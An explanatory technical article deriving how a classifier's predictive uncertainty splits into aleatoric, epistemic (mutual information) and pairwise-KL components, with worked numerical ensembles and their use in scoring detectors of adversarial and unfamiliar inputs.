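# Splitting a classifier's predictive uncertainty into aleatoric, epistemic and KL-divergence parts, and using them to detect adversarial inputs

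## What do aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty mean for a classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most neural-network classifiers produce a probability for each class in a final step called softmax, and these probabilities sum to one. Predictive uncertainty is doubt about the right class for a particular input. Researchers commonly divide it into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model. The division matters for safety because high epistemic uncertainty could be a warning that an input is unlike the training data or that someone has tampered with it.

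*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to two interpretations of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. Statisticians and risk analysts later used the terms for two parts of a model's total uncertainty, and machine-learning researchers adopted them in the 2010s.

### One output, two causes

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. For a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the best available answer is probability one half for each class. This uncertainty is aleatoric because the image itself is ambiguous. People labelling it would also disagree, and ten thousand more training digits would not change that. The same classifier might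 give identical probabilities for a photograph of an ankle boot. That uncertainty is epistemic because none of the ten classes fits and training did not determine how the network should respond to footwear.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, define epistemic uncertainty as the part that further information could reduce and aleatoric uncertainty as the part it could not. Uncertainty about the result of a coin toss is aleatoric, while a person who speaks no Swahili has epistemic uncertainty about whether "kichwa" means head or tail, because a dictionary would settle it. In machine learning, the further information is usually more training data, which, as *Machine Learning* (2025) notes, would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the chosen inputs and models,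 since a second measurement of each object can separate classes that overlapped on the first. Much of the dispute over the definitions starts with this dependence.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on increasingly large subsets of a mix of clear and ambiguous digits to test whether more data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. The spread of the softmax output, their measure of aleatoric uncertainty, stayed roughly constant. They estimated epistemic uncertainty from the density of training examples around an input in the network's internal representation, with lower density meaning higher uncertainty. This density rose with more data, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty fell.

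You can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty using one network's output, because knowledge and ignorance can produce the same class probabilities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. A forecaster who knows for certain that the coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2. A forecaster who knows nothing about the coin, and considers every possible bias equally likely, averages over the biases and also gets 1/2.

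A real network's output for an unfamiliar input also need not be spread out at all. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned that people often mistake softmax output for the model's confidence, even though a single fitted function can give a class probability close to 1 for an input far from any training data. Mukhoti and colleagues compared their digits with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures that the networks had not trained on. Softmax output was more spread out for ambiguous digits than for clear ones, so it tracked aleatoric uncertainty well, but for clothing it took arbitrary values that overlapped with those for digits. One cause, according to *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022), is feature collapse, in which a network maps an unfamiliar image close to its internal representation of a familiar one.

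Mukhoti and colleagues also proved that some networks must rank inputs wrongly. Suppose an ensemble disagrees more about input A than about input B, while its averaged predictions for A and B are equally spread out. Then at least one member gives a less spread-out prediction for A than for B, and anyone who had trained only that member would conclude that A was the safer input. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) accepts that softmax output mixes the two kinds of uncertainty but disputes that it carries no epistemic information. That seems right when hardly any of the familiar inputs are ambiguous, because a spread-out prediction then probably points to an unfamiliar input. When the data contain both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, a spread-out prediction could come from either.

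### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Three formulas make "spread out" and "disagree" exact. Write a prediction over K classes as probabilities p₁, …, p_K. Its entropy is

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ.

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. The prediction (0.5, 0.5) has entropy 0.693, and (0.9, 0.1) has 0.325. A prediction spread evenly over ten digits has entropy 2.303.

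Cross-entropy involves two distributions:

H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ.

Cross-entropy measures the average surprise of a forecaster who predicts q when outcomes follow p. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.693. It is also the usual training loss for classifiers. In training, p gives the correct label a probability of 1, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave that label. The loss is 0.105 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.303 if it was 0.1. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, point out that this loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score only by predicting the true probabilities. Training therefore pushes a network towards giving each label a probability of one half on a digit that people label both ways. It doesn't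 push the network towards any particular probabilities on the boot, because the training data contains no boots.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra surprise that comes from using q in place of p:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ) = H(p, q) − H(p).

With the same numbers, KL(p‖q) = 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on their order, since swapping them gives KL(q‖p) = 0.511.

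KL divergence also has no upper limit. It is 2.76 from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.999, 0.001), and 6.21 from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.999999, 0.000001). It becomes infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to a class that has nonzero probability in the first. In the opposite direction, from either lopsided prediction to (0.5, 0.5), the divergence cannot exceed 0.693. A prediction that gives a class almost no probability can therefore dominate an average of KL divergences measured to it, but have little effect on an average of divergences measured from it.

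### Where several predictions come from

A single output doesn't show why a classifier is uncertain, so the usual remedy is to collect several predictions for the same input, each from an ensemble member, and average them to get the mean prediction. On the ambiguous digit, well-trained networks should all give roughly one half to each class. On the boot, one network may give 0.99 to the 1 and another 0.99 to the 7. The mean prediction is about one half in both cases, but the networks disagree only on the boot.

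Bayesian statistics supplies the theory. It starts from a prior distribution over the network's weights w (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses the training data D to turn this into a posterior, p(w | D), which favours weights that explain the data. The ideal prediction for an input x averages over all possible weights, and M members approximate it:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, wₘ).

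A broad posterior means that many different networks remain plausible given the data, which is epistemic uncertainty. The posterior is intractable for deep networks (*Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, 2026), so practitioners approximate it. Five approximation methods recur in the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

Deep ensembles are the simplest method. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train M networks on the full dataset, each with different random starting weights and a different random ordering of the examples, and average their probabilities. They recommend M = 5. Training each network on its own random resample of the data made results worse in their experiments, since a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The drawback of ensembles is that five networks take five times the training, memory and storage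 of one.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero during training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on at test time and run the same input through the network many times. Each pass uses a different random subset of units, which gives a different ensemble member. They showed that this approximates Bayesian inference. But the same dropout rate controls both how strongly training restrains the network and how much the members differ.

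Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w), often a separate Gaussian (bell curve) over each weight, and adjusts q to minimise KL(q‖posterior). That divergence cannot be evaluated directly, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising the average log-probability that networks drawn from q give to the training labels, minus KL(q‖prior). Members are then random draws from q. Storing a mean and a width for every weight doubles the number of parameters. The divergence in this direction heavily penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so a single Gaussian tends to settle on one peak and miss the others.

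The Laplace approximation is applied after ordinary training. It centers a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there, so weights that can change without hurting the fit get a wide spread. *laplax* (2025), a software package for the method, presents it as a way to make a standard network Bayesian without retraining. Practical versions often apply it only to the last layer, which leaves out uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

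Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws sets of network weights from the posterior by simulating a particle that moves over a surface defined by how probable the weights are. Its samples are exact given unlimited time, so researchers use it as the reference method, but it requires an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) spread the work over 512 specialised processors. Their run on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, used as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They caution that even this cannot guarantee that the sampler has reached every important region of the posterior.

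These methods differ most in whether their members come from one solution or from many. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks by the share of test images on which their predicted labels differ. Networks from different random starts reached similar accuracy with very different predictions. Samples from dropout, or from a Gaussian fitted around one trained network, stayed close to the predictions of the network they came from. This difference in diversity grew on harder datasets. Variational inference and Laplace, in their usual Gaussian forms, also stay near one solution. HMC is an intermediate case. A single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, but Izmailov and colleagues found that one chain travels through connected regions containing very different functions. For some test images, the probability of the true label swung between nearly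 1 and nearly 0 across successive samples.

All of these methods except HMC are rough approximations of the posterior, and Izmailov and colleagues measured how rough some of them are. They used total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities, and averaged it over the CIFAR-10 test images. The distance from the HMC prediction was 0.190 for a single ordinary network, 0.136 for variational inference and 0.115 for a deep ensemble of 50 networks, compared with 0.074 between separate HMC chains. Deep ensembles, which many people describe as a non-Bayesian alternative, were therefore closer to the Bayesian answer than variational inference was.

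### Adversarial and unfamiliar inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. In an example that Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce, replacing "this" with "that" in a scathing film review changes the predicted sentiment from negative to positive. For images, the attacker adds a perturbation η to the original x, and a perturbation budget ε limits the size of η. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's aim as finding the perturbation that maximises the classifier's loss on the correct label without changing any pixel by more than ε. If pixel values range from 0 to 255, a budget of 1% of the range allows each value to change by up to 2.55, which a person would hardly notice.

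Solving this exactly is hard, so attackers use the gradient, which gives the loss's response to a small change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated smaller steps, typically 10 to 40, and pulls the image back within the budget whenever a step leaves it. PGD usually finds stronger attacks because it can change direction between steps.

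An out-of-distribution input, such as the boot among the digits, comes from a different source than the training data. It can occur without an attacker and can look nothing like a training example, whereas an adversarial image stays close to a genuine one.

### Scoring a detector

A detector uses an uncertainty measure as a score and treats inputs with higher scores as more suspect. The standard measure of its quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as an out-of-distribution image, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If two unfamiliar images score 0.6 and 0.3 and two familiar ones score 0.4 and 0.1, the unfamiliar image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that negative cases tend to score higher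 than positive ones. Izmailov and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, using images from the similar collection CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar cases. With the probability of the predicted class as the score, they obtained an AUROC of 0.857 from HMC and 0.853 from a deep ensemble.

AUROC involves no threshold, but a working system needs one. In selective prediction, the classifier answers only when its uncertainty is at or below a threshold τ and otherwise declines, perhaps passing the input to a person. Gal and Ghahramani give the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code. Feng and colleagues, among others, measure accuracy on the accepted inputs over a range of thresholds, because a lower τ raises accuracy by rejecting more inputs. The source of the uncertainty hardly matters in selective prediction, because a clerk should check a smudged digit that could be a 1 or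 a 7 as well as any more unusual input. If a detector of adversarial inputs flags that smudged digit, however, it raises a false alarm, as Smith and Gal observe.

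## How is total predictive uncertainty split into two parts?

To flag the ankle boot but not the smudged digit, a detector needs a score that rises when ensemble members disagree and stays low when they all give the same uncertain answer. The usual approach is to take the entropy of the mean prediction as the total uncertainty and subtract the average entropy of the members' predictions. The remainder is zero when the members agree and positive otherwise.

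### Deriving the split

Let pₘ be the prediction of member m, with probability pₘₖ for class k. The mean prediction p̄ then gives class k the probability p̄ₖ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ. The KL divergence from one member to the mean is

KL(pₘ‖p̄) = Σₖ pₘₖ ln pₘₖ − Σₖ pₘₖ ln p̄ₖ.

The first sum is −H(pₘ). Now average both sums over the M members. In the second sum, ln p̄ₖ is the same for every member, so averaging just replaces pₘₖ with p̄ₖ. That sum becomes Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ, which is −H(p̄). Therefore

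(1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ),

and rearranging gives the standard split:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄).

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the average KL divergence from the members to the mean is the mutual information, which serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. The equation is exact for any set of predictions, whether they come from dropout, a posterior or separately trained networks (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026, *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*). KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so the mutual information is zero only when all members give the same prediction.

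Mutual information measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two quantities are a member picked at random and a class drawn from that member's prediction. Suppose two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If we don't know which member was picked, the two classes are equally likely and the entropy is 0.693. Knowing the member lowers it to 0.325, a reduction of 0.368. Knowing the class reduces uncertainty about the member by the same amount. Before we see the class, the two members are equally likely and the entropy is 0.693. Afterwards, the odds are nine to one in favour of one member and the entropy is 0.325.

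### Where the split came from

This symmetry made the measure practical. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, studied active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label next. They wanted the example whose label would most reduce the entropy of the posterior over the model's parameters. Calculating this directly is usually intractable, because the posterior has many dimensions and the program would need a new one for every possible label of every candidate example. The reversed calculation needs only entropies over classes and a single posterior. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), since it selects inputs where the mean prediction is uncertain but individual settings of the parameters give confident predictions. Selecting by total entropy alone can waste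 labels by repeatedly choosing inputs that are simply noisy.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, labelled the equation's terms total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They worked on regression, where the output is a number, so their entropies are for continuous distributions. In one experiment, they clustered 750 training points around three input values and varied the noise with the input. Epistemic uncertainty was highest where training points were scarce, but total uncertainty didn't distinguish those regions.

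Smith and Gal applied the split to classifiers with dropout samples as the members, and used it to study adversarial inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Depeweg and colleagues with formalising the split and Smith and Gal with popularising it.

### Four small ensembles

Each ensemble below has two members and two classes.

| Ensemble | Member 1 | Member 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Mutual information |
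|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| C | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.98, 0.02) | 0.0779 | 0.0770 | 0.0009 |
| D | (1 − 10⁻¹², 10⁻¹²) | (0.98, 0.02) | 0.0560 | 0.0490 | 0.0070 |

Ensemble A is like the ambiguous digit. Both members give even odds, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. Ensemble B has the same mean prediction and therefore the same total uncertainty, but just over half of it comes from disagreement between its members.

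In C, both members are nearly sure of the first class and differ by one percentage point, so the total uncertainty is small and almost all aleatoric. D has a lower total because its mean prediction is (0.99, 0.01), compared with (0.985, 0.015) for C, but its mutual information is about eight times as high. A detector would therefore treat D as the safer input if it used total uncertainty, but C if it used mutual information.

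D also shows that mutual information can stay small when members disagree greatly. One member gives the second class a probability of one in fifty and the other gives it one in a trillion, but the mutual information is only 0.0070. Mutual information compares each member with a mean that includes that member, which limits the divergence. The expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL) compares members directly with each other and has no such limit.

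### Why mutual information cannot exceed the total

Every term −pₖ ln pₖ in an entropy is zero or positive, because a probability lies between 0 and 1 and its logarithm is never positive. Each member's entropy is therefore at least zero, and so is the average. Since mutual information equals the total minus this average,

0 ≤ mutual information ≤ H(p̄).

Mutual information equals total uncertainty only when every member gives some class a probability of 1. For example, if 99 of 100 members give the first of two classes a probability of 1 and the other member gives the second class a probability of 1, the mean prediction is (0.99, 0.01), and the total uncertainty of 0.056 is all mutual information.

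Smith and Gal point out that an attacker who creates an adversarial input by raising the probability of a wrong class tends to lower the entropy of the prediction. If the mean prediction becomes confident, the mutual information must also be low, however the ensemble members differ.

The number of members, M, also limits the mutual information. The average p̄ₖ includes pₘₖ/M, so the ratio pₘₖ/p̄ₖ is never more than M, and no member's divergence from the mean can exceed ln M. The total uncertainty also cannot exceed ln K for K classes. Mutual information is therefore at most the smaller of ln M and ln K, a bound that Christensen and colleagues also prove. For five members classifying ten digits, mutual information is at most 1.609, although the total can reach 2.303.

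When the mean prediction is confident, the maximum mutual information is even lower for a small ensemble. In D, the two members' probabilities for the second class must add up to 0.02 to give a mean of 0.01, so they can't be further apart than 0 and 0.02. D therefore has essentially the highest mutual information possible for two members with this mean.

### Splitting the variance instead

Variance can replace entropy as the measure of spread. For regression, Depeweg and colleagues used the law of total variance to write the total variance as the sum of an aleatoric part, the average of the members' variances, and an epistemic part, the variance of their mean outputs.

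This doesn't carry over directly to classes, which have no numerical values. It makes no sense to average "cat" and "lorry". Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, instead treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Let Yₖ be 1 if the label is class k and 0 otherwise. A variable that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the split for class k is

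p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ(1 − pₘₖ) + (1/M) Σₘ (pₘₖ − p̄ₖ)².

The equation holds because, when the right side is expanded, the averages of pₘₖ² cancel and leave p̄ₖ − p̄ₖ². The last term on the right is the variance of the members' probabilities for class k, written Varₖ below. In ensemble B, each class has a total uncertainty of 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. Summed over the classes, the total is 0.50, of which 0.18 is aleatoric and 0.32 epistemic.

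The entropy and variance splits can both be defined in terms of prediction loss. Suppose one ensemble member is right but a forecaster doesn't know which. The total uncertainty is the lowest average loss the forecaster can achieve. The aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest average loss the forecaster could achieve if told which member is right, and the epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two. The logarithmic loss used in training gives the entropy split, and squared error gives the variance split.

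The class-by-class form can also show which classes need more data, which a single overall score cannot do. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a cancer scan for which an ensemble had negligible epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but high epistemic uncertainty about lung cancer and lymphoma. They suggest that experts could label more scans of those two cancers.

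Variance performed much like mutual information as an overall score in their tests. For five networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house-number photographs as the unfamiliar inputs, the AUROC was 0.761 for variance and 0.760 for mutual information. For networks trained on clothing pictures and tested on handwritten digits, it was 0.882 for variance and 0.895 for mutual information.

Variance is also easier to approximate without an ensemble. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) estimates the epistemic part using the squared length of the gradient of a class probability with respect to one network's weights. This measures how much the probability would change if the weights changed slightly. The estimate relies on the strong assumption that all weights are equally uncertain and vary independently.

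### Softmax variance as an approximation to mutual information

Before the label-wise split appeared, researchers were already using the variance of softmax outputs to detect adversarial inputs, with little theory behind it. Smith and Gal explained its success by showing that it approximates mutual information. Their argument starts from

mutual information = Σₖ [(1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ ln pₘₖ − p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ].

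Replacing ln p with p − 1, the first term of its Taylor series around p = 1, turns each p ln p into p² − p. Subtracting the aleatoric entropy from the total then cancels the linear terms, because the members' probabilities average to p̄ₖ, and leaves Σₖ Varₖ. The softmax variance score is this sum divided by the number of classes, which doesn't affect the ranking of inputs. The same replacement turns the total and aleatoric entropies into the total and aleatoric parts of the variance split, so the variance split can be seen as a rough version of the entropy split.

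The approximation is good for probabilities near 1 and poor for small ones. At p = 0.01, ln p is −4.61 but p − 1 is only −0.99. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, instead expand the entropy around the mean prediction. The first-order terms vanish because the members' deviations from the mean average to zero. The second derivative of −p ln p is −1/p, which gives

mutual information ≈ ½ Σₖ Varₖ / p̄ₖ.

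Dividing by p̄ₖ gives variance in the predicted probability of a rare class more weight than equal variance for a common class. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, derived the same form for Bayesian models trained on a large number n of examples. In that setting, the variance of each predicted probability shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so doubling the data roughly halves the mutual information. For two classes the formula reduces to Var/(2p(1 − p)), which they credit to MacKay (1992). Their proof assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities and that the data can identify the parameters, which is doubtful for deep networks.

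The four ensembles show how much the weighting matters. The variances here divide by M, as in the split above.

| Ensemble | Mutual information | Σₖ Varₖ | ½ Σₖ Varₖ / p̄ₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.368 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| C | 0.00086 | 0.00005 | 0.00085 |
| D | 0.00698 | 0.00020 | 0.00505 |

In B both approximations give 0.320, since the mean probabilities are one half and the weights equal 1. In D, plain variance is about 35 times smaller than mutual information, while the weighted version is 72% of it. If two members instead predict (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), the summed variance is again 0.00020, but the mutual information is also about 0.00020. Plain variance therefore gives the same score to a trivial difference near even odds as to a disagreement over whether a class is possible at all.

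Toure and Stephens trace this to a limit on variance. The variance of a probability with mean p̄ₖ cannot exceed p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ), so it approaches zero as the class becomes rarer. Plain variance also gives little information about which class the members disagree over when there are only two classes, because the two variances are always equal. Mutual information can be divided between classes, and class k contributes exactly (1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ ln(pₘₖ/p̄ₖ). In D, the rare class contributes over 99% of the mutual information.

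Toure and Stephens tested their weighted score on a network that graded eye disease, using 39,970 retinal photographs from three collections. They used the score for the severe grades to decide which cases to refer to a doctor. Averaged over different referral rates, their measure of severe cases wrongly kept as safe was 34.7% lower than with mutual information and 56.2% lower than with variance baselines. Some of the gain over mutual information probably comes from focusing on the severe grades, which isn't possible with a single overall score.

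The weighted formula can also fail for rare classes, because 1/p̄ₖ becomes very large and the omitted terms of the expansion grow with it. Toure and Stephens treat the approximation as unreliable for a class when the ratio of the third-order term to the second-order term exceeds 0.3. This check needs more than two members, because two values always lie symmetrically around their mean, which makes the third-order term zero. It would not flag D, even though the approximation misses 28% of the mutual information there. Calculating mutual information exactly takes very little computation with a handful of members, so the expansion is mainly useful for explaining what the measure responds to.

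### What a small ensemble misses

Mutual information calculated exactly for five members is only an estimate of the value for a very large ensemble. Christensen and colleagues show that this estimate is too low on average when the members are independent draws from one distribution. The average member entropy is unbiased because each member's entropy is a fair sample. The entropy of the mean prediction is too low on average because a small sample tends to miss some of the variety among possible networks, which makes its mean less spread out on average. If p̄_∞ is the mean prediction of an unlimited ensemble, the expected shortfall is exactly the average of KL(p̄‖p̄_∞) over possible samples.

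Suppose half of all possible networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and half predict (0.1, 0.9). An unlimited ensemble has a mutual information of 0.368. An ensemble of two randomly drawn networks has a mutual information of zero if their predictions match and 0.368 if they differ. Each case occurs half the time, so the average estimate is 0.184, half the correct value. With five members, the average rises to about 0.299. Measured epistemic uncertainty can therefore grow with ensemble size even when the input and training data stay the same, which makes comparisons between ensembles of different sizes misleading.

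Christensen and colleagues reduce the bias with the jackknife, a general statistical correction that recalculates an estimate with each observation left out in turn. Write Î for the mutual information of all M members and Î₋ᵢ for its value without member i. The corrected estimate is

M Î − ((M − 1)/M) Σᵢ Î₋ᵢ.

If the bias is roughly b/M for some constant b, each smaller ensemble has a bias of b/(M − 1), so the first term contains a bias of b and the second subtracts the same b. The correction needs no further training or predictions. In the five-member example, it raises the average estimate from 0.299 to 0.374, slightly above the correct 0.368.

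For two members, the correction doubles the mutual information, since a single member has none. This gives the right average in the example, but a pair that disagrees scores 0.736, which is more than the maximum entropy for two classes. Corrected values can therefore violate the bounds proved above. Christensen and colleagues also caution that the correction may leave some bias when there are few members, especially for very confident predictions. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, corrected mutual information stayed mostly flat as they added members, but only once there were at least as many members as classes. Before that, it kept rising.

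The members of a deep ensemble differ only through randomness in training, not in their data, so neither adding members nor correcting for ensemble size can recover the variation that comes from the choice of data. Jain and Bates measured this variation by training ensembles on many randomly reweighted copies of each dataset. They divided the resulting mutual information into a part due to training randomness and a part due to the choice of data. Across three image datasets and one of news articles, the data part was between 0.21 and 0.55 times the size of the training part. An ordinary deep ensemble's mutual information was 0.83 to 0.94 times the training part and ranked inputs in nearly the same order as that part, so deep ensembles captured most of the larger part.

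## What does the KL divergence between ensemble members add?

Mutual information captures little of the disagreement in ensemble D, but comparing the members directly reveals it. Researchers measure this kind of disagreement by averaging KL divergences in several ways, and three of the resulting scores are easy to confuse.

### Three measures of disagreement

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define the disagreement of a deep ensemble as the sum of the divergences from the members to the mean prediction:

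disagreement = Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄).

Mutual information is the average of the same divergences, so this score is M times mutual information. With five networks, a mutual information of 0.2 corresponds to a disagreement of 1.0. For a fixed M, both scores rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC, but a threshold chosen for one needs rescaling for the other. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the score to find the images on which networks trained on handwritten digits agreed most and least. Among letters, which the networks had never seen, they agreed most on "I", which looks like a 1.

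The expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL) leaves out the mean and compares members with each other:

EPKL = (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(pᵢ‖pⱼ).

Both i and j run over all M members, so the average includes each pair in both orders and M comparisons of a member with itself, which are all zero. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) traces this measure to Andrey Malinin's 2019 doctoral thesis. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) also credits the thesis with the result that EPKL is never smaller than mutual information.

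Reverse mutual information swaps the two arguments of mutual information, so that each divergence runs from the mean to a member:

reverse mutual information = (1/M) Σⱼ KL(p̄‖pⱼ).

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) introduced reverse mutual information as a measure of ensemble diversity. It averages the KL divergence from the ensemble's mean prediction to each member, which is the opposite direction to the one used in mutual information. The direction matters when one member gives a class almost no probability, because only a divergence to that member can then become very large.

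### Why EPKL is the sum of the other two

Start with the divergence between two members:

KL(pᵢ‖pⱼ) = Σₖ pᵢₖ ln pᵢₖ − Σₖ pᵢₖ ln pⱼₖ.

Now average over all i and j. The first sum doesn't involve j, so it becomes minus the average member entropy. In the second sum, i appears only in pᵢₖ and j only in ln pⱼₖ, so the two can be averaged separately. Write Lₖ = (1/M) Σⱼ ln pⱼₖ for the average log-probability of class k. Then

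EPKL = (1/M) Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ ln pᵢₖ − Σₖ p̄ₖ Lₖ.

Subtracting and adding Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ gives

EPKL = [(1/M) Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ ln pᵢₖ − Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ] + [Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ − Σₖ p̄ₖ Lₖ].

The first bracket is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average member entropy, which is mutual information. The second is the average of KL(p̄‖pⱼ) over members, which is reverse mutual information. Therefore

EPKL = mutual information + reverse mutual information.

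The four ensembles from the previous section have these values:

| Ensemble | Total | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information | EPKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.879 |
| C | 0.0779 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0018 |
| D | 0.0560 | 0.0070 | 0.112 | 0.119 |

In C, EPKL is about twice the mutual information, so it adds no information. Alamri and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the members' predictions are close to each other. EPKL is the sum of mutual information and reverse mutual information, which are both approximately ½ Σₖ Varₖ / p̄ₖ and differ only in smaller, third-order terms.

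"Close" here means that the ratio of the members' probabilities for each class is near one. The probabilities in D differ by only two percentage points, but those for the second class differ by a factor of twenty billion, and EPKL is 17 times the mutual information. Mutual information is about eight times as high for D as for C, while EPKL is about 67 times as high. Using EPKL instead of mutual information can therefore change the ranking of inputs substantially, but only where the members' probabilities for some class differ by a large factor.

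### Two conventions and the cost of computing EPKL

Some researchers leave out the comparisons of a member with itself. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, divide the sum over distinct pairs by M(M − 1) instead of M². The omitted terms are zero, so this only multiplies EPKL by M/(M − 1). The score doubles for two members, to 1.758 in B, and rises by a quarter for five. The identity then needs the same factor:

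EPKL over distinct pairs = (M/(M − 1)) × (mutual information + reverse mutual information).

The distinct-pairs version has an advantage when comparing ensembles of different sizes. If the members are drawn independently, every pair is a fair sample of two possible networks, so the estimate is correct on average for any M. Suppose again that half of all possible networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and half predict (0.1, 0.9). The EPKL of two randomly drawn networks is either 0 or 1.758, with equal probability. Its average is 0.879, which is also the EPKL of an unlimited ensemble. In the same example, mutual information for two networks averaged only half its correct value.

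Gillis and Trappenberg put the cost of EPKL at order M²C for C classes, and Gillis and colleagues give this cost as a reason to use a faster score based on the two most probable classes. That is the cost of evaluating every pair, but the proof above shows that there is no need to do so. The formula can be rearranged as

EPKL = Σₖ [(1/M) Σᵢ pᵢₖ ln pᵢₖ − p̄ₖ Lₖ].

For each class, the rearranged formula requires only the averages of pₖ, ln pₖ and pₖ ln pₖ over the members, so the full calculation takes order M×C operations. With 2,000 dropout samples and 1,000 classes, it uses each of the two million probabilities once, while comparing all pairs involves four billion terms. The bracket in the formula is the covariance, across members, between a class probability and its logarithm.

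### A score with no upper limit

Unlike mutual information, EPKL can exceed the total uncertainty. In D it is 0.119, more than twice the total of 0.0560, and in B it is 0.879 against a total of 0.693. In both cases, subtracting EPKL from the entropy of the mean prediction would leave a negative aleatoric uncertainty, which makes no sense. Malinin and Gales concluded that only mutual information splits the total "cleanly".

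Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, call that conclusion mistaken, because EPKL belongs with a different total. Cross-entropy is entropy plus KL divergence, so averaging over all pairs gives

(1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ H(pᵢ, pⱼ) = (1/M) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + EPKL.

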